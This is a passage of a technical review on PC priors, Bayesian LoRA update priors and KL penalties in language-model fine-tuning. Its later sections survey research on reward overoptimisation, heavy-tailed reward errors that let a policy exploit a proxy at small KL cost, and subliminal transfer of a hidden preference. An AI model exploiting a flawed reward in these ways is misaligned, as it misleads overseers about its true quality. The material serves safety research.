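### A few large effects among many small ones

PC priors fail clearly in one setting relevant to large neural networks. Suppose a regression has p coefficients, and only a small number s of them differ from zero. An analyst gives each coefficient β_i its own standard deviation σ_i and puts the same exponential prior, with rate λ, on every σ_i. This prior never makes a coefficient exactly zero, so Simpson and colleagues count a coefficient as negligible if its size is below 1/p. They then ask what λ an oracle who already knew s would choose so that the expected number of coefficients above that threshold under the prior is s.

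A coefficient is σ_i times a standard Gaussian draw z, so it exceeds 1/p when σ_i exceeds 1/(p|z|). The expected number above the threshold is therefore

$$p\,\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[e^{-\lambda/(p|z|)}\right].$$

Simpson and colleagues state that the oracle's λ grows like p/ln p. Their proof shows that the probability that a coefficient is negligible is at most a constant times (λ/p) ln p. Since nearly all the coefficients should be negligible, this probability must be close to one, so λ must grow at least as fast as p/ln p. The logarithm appears because a coefficient can be tiny even when σ_i is not, if z is close to zero.

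That rate is only a minimum. With p = 1,000, p/ln p is about 145, and setting λ to that value in the formula gives roughly 710 coefficients above 0.001. Reducing the number to 10 requires λ ≈ 5,600.

Either value of λ rules out large effects. With λ = 145, the probability that any of the 1,000 coefficients exceeds 0.5 is about 6 in a billion. With λ = 5,600, the probability that any exceeds even 0.01 is about 3 in 10 million. The exponential has only one parameter, λ, so setting it high enough to make most coefficients negligible also leaves almost no probability in the tail.

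A prior with a heavier tail fixes this, such as a half-Cauchy on each σ_i, which gives the horseshoe prior on the coefficients. If its scale is also set so that 10 of the 1,000 coefficients are expected to exceed 0.001, the expected number above 0.01 is 1 and the expected number above 0.1 is 0.1, because the number falls only tenfold when the threshold rises tenfold. Simpson and colleagues recommend this change and say that sparse problems are the only case they have met where exponential tails cause trouble.

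They also argue that the problem is the base model. A base model in which each coefficient is separately zero differs from one in which only a few coefficients are nonzero. A prior built on the second would first put an exponential penalty on the number of nonzero coefficients, then put PC priors on the coefficients selected. This keeps constant-rate penalisation but requires a difficult search over subsets of coefficients. In the preprint, they leave open whether high-dimensional problems need heavy tails or whether heavy tails just reduce the harm from a poorly chosen base model.

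### What this implies for models with very many parameters

A separate PC prior on the size of each weight change looks like a poor choice for a language model if fine-tuning needs a few substantial changes among billions of negligible ones. If useful changes are small and spread widely, the theorem matters much less. Which case applies is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between changes in weights and in token probabilities.

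Putting a single prior on the scale of the whole update avoids multiplying the exponential tail across billions of weights. Smoothing methods already work this way. *Penalized complexity priors for degrees of freedom in Bayesian P-splines* (2015) puts one PC prior on the scale shared by all K coefficients of a curve, and divides the prior's rate by √K to account for the number of coefficients.

A shared scale works poorly when changes are sparse. Suppose there are 1,000 unknown means, of which one is 10 and the rest are zero, each measured with a noise standard deviation of 1. The squared measurements sum to about 1,100, giving an estimate of about 0.1 for the shared prior variance σ². Every measurement is then shrunk by about 91%, so the estimate of the one nonzero mean is about 0.9 instead of 10. The PC prior on σ would shrink it slightly further. A horseshoe prior can shrink the other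 999 measurements while leaving this one nearly intact.

This may be why the horseshoe appeals to researchers working on Bayesian neural networks. *Discussions on horseshoe regularisation for machine learning in complex and deep models* describes its strong shrinkage towards zero as particularly attractive for these networks, because their excess parameters can make them fit poorly. For fine-tuning, one compromise would be to give each layer or group of weights its own scale, with heavier tails if there are many groups.

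A root-KL penalty on the whole policy uses a single distance and has no separate scale for each weight, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. The penalty also doesn't specify which weights or behaviours should change.

### The 2017 discussion

*Statistical Science* published the 2017 paper with comments by David Dunson, Jim Hodges, James Scott, and Robert and Rousseau. In their rejoinder, Simpson and colleagues say they wrote the paper to give a broader discussion about choosing priors a concrete focus.

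Dunson (2017) warned in *Toward automated prior choice* of under-fitting, which he considered no better than over-fitting. Simpson and colleagues agree in their rejoinder that "we do not want Occam's razor to slit our throat". They reply that the exponential prior on the distance, unlike the half-normal, caused no obvious loss of real effects, and that experiments by Klein and Kneib (2016), who did not co-write the paper, confirm this. Their reply fits the seven-means calculation, although the sparse case shows that an exponential prior can also under-fit.

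Robert and Rousseau welcome the idea of putting a prior on the distance from a base model, but they find the principles too vague, regard the choice of base model as subjective, and doubt that anyone could automate it. The published paper concedes part of this. It calls its definition of a prior that forces overfitting "uncontroversially true and completely useless", and offers the zero-density rule as a condition users can check. In fine-tuning, the choice of base model is less vague because developers already have a particular reference policy, but they must still judge which model to trust.

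Robert and Rousseau also ask why the KL divergence should run from the flexible model to the base model, and they want a better reason than that only this direction works. The construction for random effects fails in the opposite direction. If a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.01 stands in for the base model, doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 doubles the usual distance but raises the reversed one by only about 10%. As the stand-in's standard deviation approaches zero, the reversed distance no longer distinguishes the two values of σ. The paper justifies its choice by interpreting the divergence from the flexible model to the base model as information lost.

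Bolin and colleagues avoid the problem by using Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. It is symmetric, and for the random effect a standard version of it equals σ exactly, without taking a limit. The objection matters more in practice for fine-tuning, because the direction of the KL divergence determines whether the penalty falls mainly on acquiring new behaviours or on losing old ones.

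On sparsity, Robert and Rousseau object to giving each coefficient an independent prior. They would add one scale shared by all the coefficients and put the PC prior on that, which is closer to how the horseshoe works. Simpson and colleagues agree in the paper that independent priors encode the wrong base model, so the disagreement is mostly about which fix is more natural. Elsewhere in the paper, they set priors jointly by dividing a total variance among components.

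Robert and Rousseau also think that a sequence of increasingly complex models ought to lead to hypothesis tests of whether the base model is true. Simpson and colleagues advise against using PC priors directly for this. They prove that such a test would give the right answer with enough data, but evidence for a true base model grows slowly, in proportion to the square root of the sample size in well-behaved cases. A PC prior is therefore unlikely to be an efficient way to establish that fine-tuning has left a behaviour unchanged.

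Robert and Rousseau point out that users still have many quantities to set when calibrating these priors. Simpson and colleagues reply mainly with evidence that results rarely depend much on λ. But Robert and Rousseau also ask why a prior should not be influential if the user can calibrate its influence. In fine-tuning, the penalty is meant to influence the result, and a setting that hardly affected it would be useless for controlling drift.

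### When the data themselves are wrong

All these studies assume that the data are reliable evidence of the true values. In the seven-means model, each measurement is correct on average, so a very large one almost certainly reflects a large true value, and a good prior should leave it nearly unchanged. A proxy reward need not be correct on average, so a very high one may not reflect a high true reward.

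Suppose the vector of seven measurements has length 20. A PC prior with U = 1 reduces the estimate to about 19, and a half-normal prior with the same tail statement reduces it to about 17. A Gaussian prior with σ fixed at 0.31, the typical size of effect this PC prior implies, reduces it to about 1.8. If the 20 is real, the PC prior does best and the fixed Gaussian's estimate is far too low. If the 20 is an error shared by all the evidence, as when a reward model consistently overrates padded answers, the ranking reverses.

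More data would not correct a shared error. After 100 sets of measurements with the same error, even the fixed Gaussian would give an estimate of about 18, because a Bayesian analysis adds up the evidence while the prior stays the same. The usual fine-tuning objective does not have this problem in the same form because it uses the average reward, so the KL penalty keeps the same weight relative to the reward however many responses are scored. A Bayesian version that treated every score as new evidence would gradually lose that protection, whichever prior it used.

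## Experiments that apply the idea to neural networks

In the models that Simpson and colleagues studied, a flexibility parameter usually has a clear meaning, such as how much schools differ. A single weight in a neural network has no such meaning, because many settings of the weights give identical predictions and the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. This makes it very hard to say how large a weight should be, so a prior for a network needs to be based on something other than the sizes of individual weights.

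### Comparing predictions instead of weights

Nalisnick and colleagues give each weight a Gaussian prior centred on its value in a reference model, and treat the prior's variance, v, as the flexibility parameter. Simpson and colleagues would take the KL divergence between two priors on the weights. Nalisnick and colleagues take it between the predictions of the flexible and reference models, and call the resulting prior a predictive complexity prior. This divergence stays finite even though the reference model is a single point, so they do not need the limiting argument used for random effects.

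If κ is the KL divergence and q(κ) is the prior density the user chooses for it, the density of v is

$$p(v)=q(\kappa(v))\left|\frac{\partial\kappa}{\partial v}\right|.$$

The prior therefore depends on the inputs. If a feature is always close to zero, its weight can change a lot without affecting the predictions, and the prior allows this. But the calculation uses only the inputs in the training data, so the prior doesn't penalise a change that affects predictions only on other inputs.

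Computing the exact divergence would mean averaging the predictions over every setting of the weights that the prior allows, which is not feasible for a network. Nalisnick and colleagues use an upper bound instead:

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mathbb{E}_w[p(y\mid w)]\,\|\,p_0(y)\bigr)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_w\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(p(y\mid w)\,\|\,p_0(y))\bigr].$$

The left side averages the networks' predictions before comparing them with those of the reference model, p0, while the right side compares each network with p0 and then averages the divergences. The inequality holds because KL divergence is convex in its first argument. The right side is easy to estimate by drawing a few random sets of weights, running the network with each set on a batch of inputs, and averaging the divergences.

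The bound can be far from the exact value. Suppose a model predicts y as a weight times x, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the reference weight is zero. The exact divergence is ½(x²v − ln(1 + x²v)) and the bound is ½x²v:

| x²v | Exact KL | Upper bound | d from exact KL | d from bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000025 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 100 | 47.7 | 50 | 9.8 | 10 |

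When v is small, positive and negative weights nearly cancel in the average prediction, although each network has changed. Near the reference model, the exact d is proportional to the variance v, while the d from the bound is proportional to the standard deviation √v, like the distance for random effects. Nalisnick and colleagues note that the bound makes the prior shrink harder towards the reference model, and they think this suits large networks. The bound also seems more relevant for controlling drift, because developers usually deploy one fine-tuned network, not an average over many.

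The formula for p(v) is a proper prior only if v and κ correspond one to one. If the divergence rose then fell as v increased, two values of v would share the same κ, and the density would not integrate to one. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the expected divergence always increases with v in networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, provided that every hidden layer has at least one active unit. They prove this for Gaussian outcomes and give a less explicit argument for class labels. With class labels, the divergence also has an upper limit, which is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, if the reference model gives five classes equal probability. The prior on κ must not extend beyond this limit. Because κ is a single number, v must be too, so a network with a separate variance for each layer needs a separate prior for each.

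### A prior on KL itself

Nalisnick and colleagues put the prior on the KL divergence, not on its square root, which makes a large difference near the reference model. An exponential prior on KL with rate λ gives the distance d the density λd·e^{−λd²/2}, which is zero at d = 0. Simpson and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a prior with zero density at the reference model forces overfitting. In the regression example with the exact divergence, the density of v also falls to zero at v = 0, which Nalisnick and colleagues describe as a strict preference for the flexible model. Replacing the exact divergence with the bound moves the peak of v's density to v = 0, but the density on the distance scale is still zero there.

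They prefer the log-Cauchy prior, under which the logarithm of the KL divergence follows a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. With their default settings, the median divergence is 1 nat. An exponential prior on d with the same median divergence gives a 6.7% probability to divergences below 0.01 nats, close to the log-Cauchy's 6.8%. For divergences above 100 nats, the exponential prior gives 0.1% and the log-Cauchy gives 6.8%.

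This deliberately departs from constant-rate penalisation. If the flexible model is far better, the aim is for "any preference for the reference model to be forgotten". That suits a reference model that is only a convenient simplification, but not one that developers trust more than the reward.

### Results on small data sets

Nalisnick and colleagues chose small data sets for their experiments so that the prior would matter.

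The simplest test used logistic regression on three medical data sets, each with 44 to 82 training examples, and computed the posterior in two ways. In three of the six resulting cases, the predictive complexity prior gave a higher test log-likelihood than a half-Cauchy prior on the scale. It tied in two and did worse in one. The largest gain, from −0.43 to −0.32, was on a data set with 7,129 features and 51 training examples.

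The regression results for neural networks are mixed. On seven standard benchmarks, the predictive complexity prior had the lowest error on three and tied on a fourth. An older shrinkage prior had the lowest error on two, and a fixed variance, for which the researchers used the better of two values, had the lowest on predicting concrete strength. Most of the differences are smaller than the reported uncertainties. On the Boston housing data, for example, the error was 2.26 ± 0.06 with the predictive complexity prior and 2.29 ± 0.33 with the fixed variance.

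The few-shot experiment is closer to fine-tuning. A network has to learn to tell apart five new classes of images from one or five labelled examples of each. It starts from parameters φ shared across many tasks, and adapts them to the new task. The reference model makes its predictions with φ unchanged, and the prior controls how far each layer may move. The model comes from Chen, Friesen and colleagues (2019), in *Modular Meta-Learning with Shrinkage*, who put a uniform prior on the variance. MAML, the older method in the first row, adapts from shared parameters with no prior on the size of the change. The accuracies, in percent, were:

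| Prior on the variance | CIFAR100, 1 example | CIFAR100, 5 examples | mini-ImageNet, 1 example | mini-ImageNet, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MAML) | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 50.3 ± 0.9 | 46.8 ± 1.9 | 58.4 ± 0.9 |
| Uniform | 39.3 ± 1.8 | 51.0 ± 1.0 | 47.7 ± 0.7 | 60.1 ± 0.8 |
| Shrinkage | 40.9 ± 1.9 | 52.7 ± 0.9 | 48.5 ± 1.9 | 60.9 ± 0.7 |
| Predictive complexity | 41.2 ± 1.8 | 52.9 ± 0.9 | 49.3 ± 1.8 | 61.9 ± 0.9 |

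The predictive complexity prior has the highest accuracy in every column, but its lead over the shrinkage prior is never more than one percentage point, which is about the size of the errors. The last two rows are also inflated, because each shows the best of 20 settings (four shapes of prior at five weights), chosen by accuracy on the test set. With five examples per class, the average accuracy over all 20 settings on mini-ImageNet is 60.5% for the predictive complexity prior and 59.3% for the shrinkage prior, excluding one shrinkage run that collapsed to 29%. On CIFAR100, the shrinkage prior has the higher average, 51.8% against 51.4%.

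The weight given to the prior matters for anyone hoping to set such a prior in advance. At its full weight, the predictive complexity prior cut one-example accuracy on mini-ImageNet to between 29% and 33%, presumably because it held the network too close to φ. The best result, 61.9%, came from an exponential prior on KL at a hundredth of its full weight. Apart from the derivative term, the logarithm of that prior is the ordinary linear KL penalty, although here it acted on the layer variances and not directly on the network's outputs.

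### The size of a LoRA update

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large model by training far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W0 and learns an update ΔW = BA, where B has only K columns and A has only K rows, and K is called the rank. A Bayesian version puts a Gaussian prior on every entry of A and B, and the user must choose its standard deviation σ. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, choose σ after training by maximising the probability of the training data averaged over possible weights. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues show how to choose it before training.

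Each entry of ΔW is a sum of K products, one factor from B and one from A. Each product has variance σ⁴, so the entry has variance

$$\theta=K\sigma^4.$$

Here θ is a variance and not the parameters of a model. Rank 8 with σ = 0.1 gives θ = 0.0008, and so does rank 16 with σ = 0.084. Different entries of ΔW are uncorrelated, so for a small update the variance of a network output f at input x is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]\approx\theta\,\|g(x)\|^2,$$

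where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the entries of ΔW. An input whose output is very sensitive to the weights can therefore change a lot under the same prior.

To estimate θ, Kuśmierczyk and colleagues use the fact that a single update affects every example. Let r_n be the difference between the label of example n and the pretrained model's prediction. If two examples have similar gradients, an update moves both predictions in the same direction, so their differences tend to agree in sign. For two different examples,

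$$\mathbb{E}[r_n r_m]\approx\theta\, g(x_n)\cdot g(x_m).$$

θ is the value that best fits all the pairs, so random noise in the labels averages out across them. The calculation needs one pass through the training data and took at most 40 seconds, compared with 30 to 40 minutes for the fine-tuning.

The approximation holds only for fairly small changes. In a small test network, the variance formula was accurate to within 2% for ranks of 8 or more when the output's average variance was below about 0.003. If the output is a probability, that is a standard deviation of about 5.5 percentage points. At a variance of 0.1, the error exceeded 50%. The estimated shift in the average prediction was less accurate, with errors of up to 17% even in the favourable range. When the researchers generated data from a known σ within this range, their method recovered it to within 4% on average for regression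 and 6% for classification, although the classification tasks each had 400,000 examples.

They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model that fills in missing words, on three sentiment tasks and one news-classification task, with 64 to 4,096 examples. Their prior gave a lower test loss than the plain fine-tuned model in all 46 runs. In all 35 runs with up to 1,024 examples, it also beat choosing σ after training. On the news task with 1,024 examples, their prior gave a loss of 0.395 nats, compared with 0.747 for the plain model, and both had an accuracy of 90.2%. Searching for σ on held-out data did slightly better than their prior.

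In these runs, the researchers trained the network first and then used the prior to work out how uncertain its predictions should be. The prior had no effect on the fine-tuned weights, so accuracy did not change and the results cannot be evidence about drift. Calibration, meaning how well the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, improved. In a further experiment, they trained with the prior in place. Calibration improved again, but accuracy fell for the smallest training sets, where the prior kept the update small. Accuracy changed little with about 1,000 examples or more.

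The prediction of how the precision 1/σ² should change with the rank K failed in practice. LoRA software usually multiplies BA by α/K, where α is a fixed constant, so θ equals α²σ⁴/K. To keep θ constant as the rank grows, the precision should fall in proportion to K^{−1/2}, but the best precision in the experiments fell almost exactly in proportion to K^{−1}. On the news task, the predicted precision at rank 4 was 3,340, not far from the best value of 2,512, but at rank 64 the prediction was 835 and the best value was 158.

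Kuśmierczyk and colleagues trace the failure to how the network makes predictions after training. Before training, both factors vary around zero, so the variance of their product is proportional to σ⁴. After training, both factors have settled on nonzero values, so a small change in one is multiplied by the trained value of the other, and the variance is proportional to σ². The formula for θ is still correct for the prior, but a scale calibrated before training may be wrong for the trained update.

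### An update-scale prior for LoRA

Combining these two ideas gives a PC prior on the size of a LoRA update. The derivation follows, but nobody appears to have tested the prior.

Write s = √θ = √K σ² for the standard deviation of one entry of ΔW. If the software multiplies by α/K, then s = ασ²/√K. For a small update, KL divergence is approximately quadratic in the entries of ΔW. Averaging over updates drawn from the prior, as in the upper bound of Nalisnick and colleagues, gives

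$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)]\approx\tfrac12\,s^2G^2,\qquad d\approx sG.$$

G² is the average squared length of the gradient of ln π0(y) with respect to ΔW, over responses y that the reference policy generates on a set of trusted prompts. A developer can estimate it before fine-tuning begins. The distance is proportional to s, so constant-rate penalisation means an exponential prior on √K σ²:

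$$p(s)=\lambda e^{-\lambda s}.$$

Putting the exponential prior on σ, as one would for a random effect, would be a mistake here because d grows with the square of σ. If both versions give a 1% probability to d > 0.1, the probability of d > 0.4 is one in 100 million with the exponential on s, but one in 10,000 with the exponential on σ. The exponential on σ also has a much smaller median distance, 0.002 instead of 0.015.

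A statement about outputs can set λ. Suppose a developer would be surprised if fine-tuning typically changed the probability of some event by more than 0.05 on the trusted prompts. Because no event's probability can change by more than d/2, the developer sets U = 0.1 for the distance, with α = 0.01. (This α is the tail probability, not the software's constant.) If G is 40, then d = 0.1 corresponds to s = 0.0025, and

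$$\lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.01}{0.0025}\approx 1{,}842.$$

This gives σ a 1% probability of exceeding 0.030 at rank 8 and 0.021 at rank 32. The prior on the distance is the same at both ranks. These changes are small enough for the approximation to hold, at least if the limits found in the small test network carry over to language models. A developer who wants to allow much larger changes could not rely on the approximation.

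Chen and colleagues prove that maximising the joint density over the scale s and the update sends the scale to zero and leaves the network at its starting point. This happens because the density of the Gaussian at the starting point grows without limit as the Gaussian narrows. An exponential prior on s does not help, because its density is finite and positive at zero. The developer has to average over possible updates while estimating the scale, or choose the scale on separate data, as Chen and colleagues do. The method is therefore more complicated than a root-KL penalty on the policy, but it keeps the gentle tail of a PC prior.

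### When the reward favours a large update

That gentle tail is also the main objection to using the prior for safety. An update-scale prior allows a larger update when the data support one, and a reward that the policy can exploit provides that support.

Suppose the reward data, treated as evidence, firmly determine 1,000 independent weight changes with a typical size of 0.01, four times the value of s that the developer called surprising. If each change has a Gaussian prior with scale s, raising s from 0.0025 to 0.01 increases the log-density of these changes by about 6,100 nats. The same increase in s lowers the log-density of the exponential prior by 1,842 × 0.0075, or about 14 nats, so that prior does little to keep s small, whether the evidence reflects real improvements or an error shared by all the scores.

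When all weight changes share the scale s, an error in the reward that favours a large update in one behaviour can also raise s and so weaken the protection for all the others. For example, if an unrelated weight change is measured with a noise standard deviation of 0.005, the estimate keeps 20% of the measured change when s = 0.0025 and 80% when s = 0.01.

Even a prior with a fixed scale loses influence as evidence accumulates. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on increasingly large, nested training sets for a common-sense reasoning task. Bayesian versions of LoRA were better calibrated than ordinary LoRA when the training set was small, but their calibration converged as it grew. Rescaling the confidence of an ordinary fine-tuned model, using a single number fitted on held-out data, was often competitive. These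 results concern calibration with accurate labels, but reinforcement learning can generate far more scored responses than these training sets contain.

### Fixed scales, caps and separate safety data

One response is to fix the scale instead of inferring it. *BLoB* (2024), a method that learns a distribution over LoRA weights during fine-tuning, centres its Gaussian prior on the pretrained weights and gives the entries of the LoRA matrix A a fixed standard deviation. A developer could choose such a value from a tail statement. In the example above, a large update would then incur the full quadratic penalty in every direction. But the prior would be an ordinary Gaussian, and only the method of choosing its width would come from the PC approach. The mixed regression results suggest that the loss in accuracy might be small.

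The scale would also have to come from a source that the reward cannot influence. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues' estimator would be a poor choice because it uses the labels of the fine-tuning data. It treats random errors as noise, but when many similar examples share an error, their residuals have the same sign, as they would with a real effect. A consistently biased reward would therefore increase the estimate of θ and weaken the prior.

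The developer could set a stricter, hard cap by cutting the exponential off at s = 0.0025, so that no amount of evidence could raise the scale further. But the weights would still have Gaussian priors with that scale, and enough evidence could push them well beyond it. To limit the change itself, the developer has to cap the measured KL divergence, which is the KL budget described earlier. The prior would then only influence where the policy ends up within the budget.

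A smaller or more constrained update can cause more unwanted change, contrary to what both replies assume. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on sequences containing only numbers, written by a copy of the same model that had been instructed to love cats. After full fine-tuning on 25,800 examples, the model named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% after a rank-1 LoRA update. Penalties on the size of the update also strengthened the effect. With 10,000 examples and a rank-256 update, the model barely picked up the preference without a penalty but picked it up strongly with one. In a related experiment with direct preference optimisation, a larger β, which should hold the model closer to its reference, also strengthened a hidden bias.

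Feng and colleagues suggest that regularisation favours simple solutions, and that a general fondness for cats may explain the data more simply than thousands of separate facts about numbers. They tuned the learning rate for each rank to find the strongest effect, and tuned the strength of the penalties too. Their results therefore show that a constrained update can carry a large unwanted change, but not that tightening a constraint always makes things worse. A strong enough penalty will prevent any change. Still, a developer could set a cautious tail statement on the trusted prompts and miss such a change, because those prompts may include no questions about animals.

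The remaining reply is to use separate safety data to set how large the update may be. Chen and colleagues already use each task's training data to determine the update and its validation data to determine the scale. A developer could replace the validation data with trusted human ratings, or with tests of behaviour that fine-tuning should preserve. The reward could then change the update but not loosen the prior. With one shared scale, the safety data could only enlarge or shrink the whole update. Chen and colleagues give each module of the network, such as a layer, its own scale, and report that only a small set of modules needed to adapt. If a harmful change were mostly in a few layers, separate scales could suppress it and keep much of the useful change elsewhere, although nobody seems to have tried this with a flawed reward.

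Safety data are usually scarce and cover only the behaviours that someone thought to test, so the estimated scale would be uncertain. A PC prior on the scale might help by keeping the update small until the safety data supported a larger one. Developers would also have to keep the tests out of the reward, because a policy trained to pass them could learn to exploit them too.

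## Experiments on penalties and imperfect rewards

Researchers need to know the true reward to test whether one penalty protects against a bad reward better than another, but in ordinary fine-tuning nobody knows it. Many experiments therefore replace human judgement with a large reward model, called the gold model. Researchers train a smaller proxy reward model on the gold model's labels, fine-tune a policy on the proxy, and track the policy's gold score.

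### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised language models against each proxy by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern they call overoptimisation.

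They plotted both scores against the square root of the KL divergence, for the same reason that PC priors use it. Their axis is d/√2, which only rescales the constants in the curves they fitted to the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They doubt that the reinforcement-learning formula holds very close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite.

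The formulas imply how much of the peak gain in gold score a policy keeps if it stops in the wrong place:

| Distance reached | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Half the distance to the peak | 75% | 85% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Twice the distance to the peak | 0% | 61% |
| Three times the distance to the peak | −300% | −30% |

In these experiments the proxy score eventually grew roughly linearly with d. When a proxy grows linearly, the best distance under a KL penalty is inversely proportional to β, so a developer whose β is wrong by a factor of two would keep 61% or 85% of the gain from reinforcement learning, depending on the direction of the error. With a root-KL penalty, no setting would stop training near the peak of the true reward, as in the example with Gaussian rewards.

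### A KL penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved in KL divergence. A stronger penalty made training settle sooner, but on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, so stopping an unpenalised run early would have given the same gold score. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Because this only widened the gap between the two scores, the researchers set the penalty coefficient β to zero in all their other experiments.

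The shared-frontier result covers only ideal policies, whereas the early-stopping finding comes from networks that were actually trained. If the early-stopping finding holds generally, a root-KL penalty could do better than an ordinary one only by stopping at a better point. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding may be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the policy, and they do not know why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

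The distance at which the gold score peaks also depends on the optimisation method, which makes it harder to choose a limit in advance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same proxy score, and its gold score peaked at a larger distance. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. A developer who learned from best-of-n experiments that d = 4 is too far could set a limit that is much too strict for reinforcement learning. Policy size mattered less: a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

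### How the safe distance depends on the data

The curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used it to relate √KL to win rates judged by GPT-4 for methods such as DPO. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. In the same paper, correcting for these methods' tendency to produce longer responses changed the win rate at each KL divergence, but it did not eliminate overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

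Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M, used to train the proxy. In their theoretical model, the gold rewards of different responses are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. The improvement in gold reward within a KL budget K is then at most

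$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from K is σd, as in the Gaussian example. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of m Gaussian draws is about σ√(2 ln m) above the average. If p were 0.01, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise this limit on the gain from 2.3σ to 4.2σ, which is less than double.

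The experimental results are consistent with this slow growth. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, and the difference between the two logarithmic fits was clear only for the larger proxies. The pattern held when they added noise that changed a third of the labels.

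According to Aouad and colleagues' theory, the KL budget should grow like ln(pM), so doubling the number of comparisons, M, justifies only about 0.7 nats more. This can guide a developer in adjusting the budget when the data change, but not in setting the initial budget, because p is an idealised quantity that is hard to measure. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and exact exponential tilting instead of reinforcement learning, so they neither support nor contradict the early-stopping finding.

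### When rare errors are enormous

An error in the reward has a heavy tail if the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can then fail completely. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. When the heavy tail comes from the error, such a policy may do no better than the reference policy on the true reward.

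Suppose the reference policy produces an error of at least x with probability 1/x³, and a new policy produces one with probability 10/x. The new policy gains at least about 10 units of proxy reward whatever x is:

| Size of error, x | Reference probability | New probability | KL (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
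| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00029 | 0.024 |

As the error grows, the policy needs to produce it less often, so the divergence shrinks. Taking the square root makes the penalty shrink more slowly, but it still goes to zero as the divergence does. With λ = 2.30, the root-KL penalty in the last row is 0.06, while the gain is at least 10.

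The square-root penalty could still keep training that moves in small steps from ever leaving the reference policy, provided λ exceeds the reward's standard deviation. That would block the exploit, but also any real improvement. If the reward's tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, no value of λ gives even this protection.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. For one model, Starling 7B-alpha, 16,000 scores on ordinary chatbot text were roughly Gaussian. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and would gain less than 0.03 in reward. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it cannot rule out rarer and larger errors. A developer can remove the danger of heavy tails by using a bounded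 reward, such as one that only marks answers right or wrong.

Optimising a proxy reward can fail even when its errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the errors have light tails and are independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on the true reward. In one of their examples, only responses whose true reward is within one standard deviation of average receive noisy scores. The very highest scores then go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, and selecting for those scores brings the true reward back to average.

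### Penalties based on chi-squared divergence

Instead of changing how the penalty grows with KL, one can replace the KL divergence. The chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y\frac{(\pi(y)-\pi_0(y))^2}{\pi_0(y)},$$

reacts much more strongly when a policy makes a rare response common:

| Change in a response's probability | KL (nats) | d | √χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
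| From 0.0001 to 0.5 | 3.91 | 2.80 | 50 |

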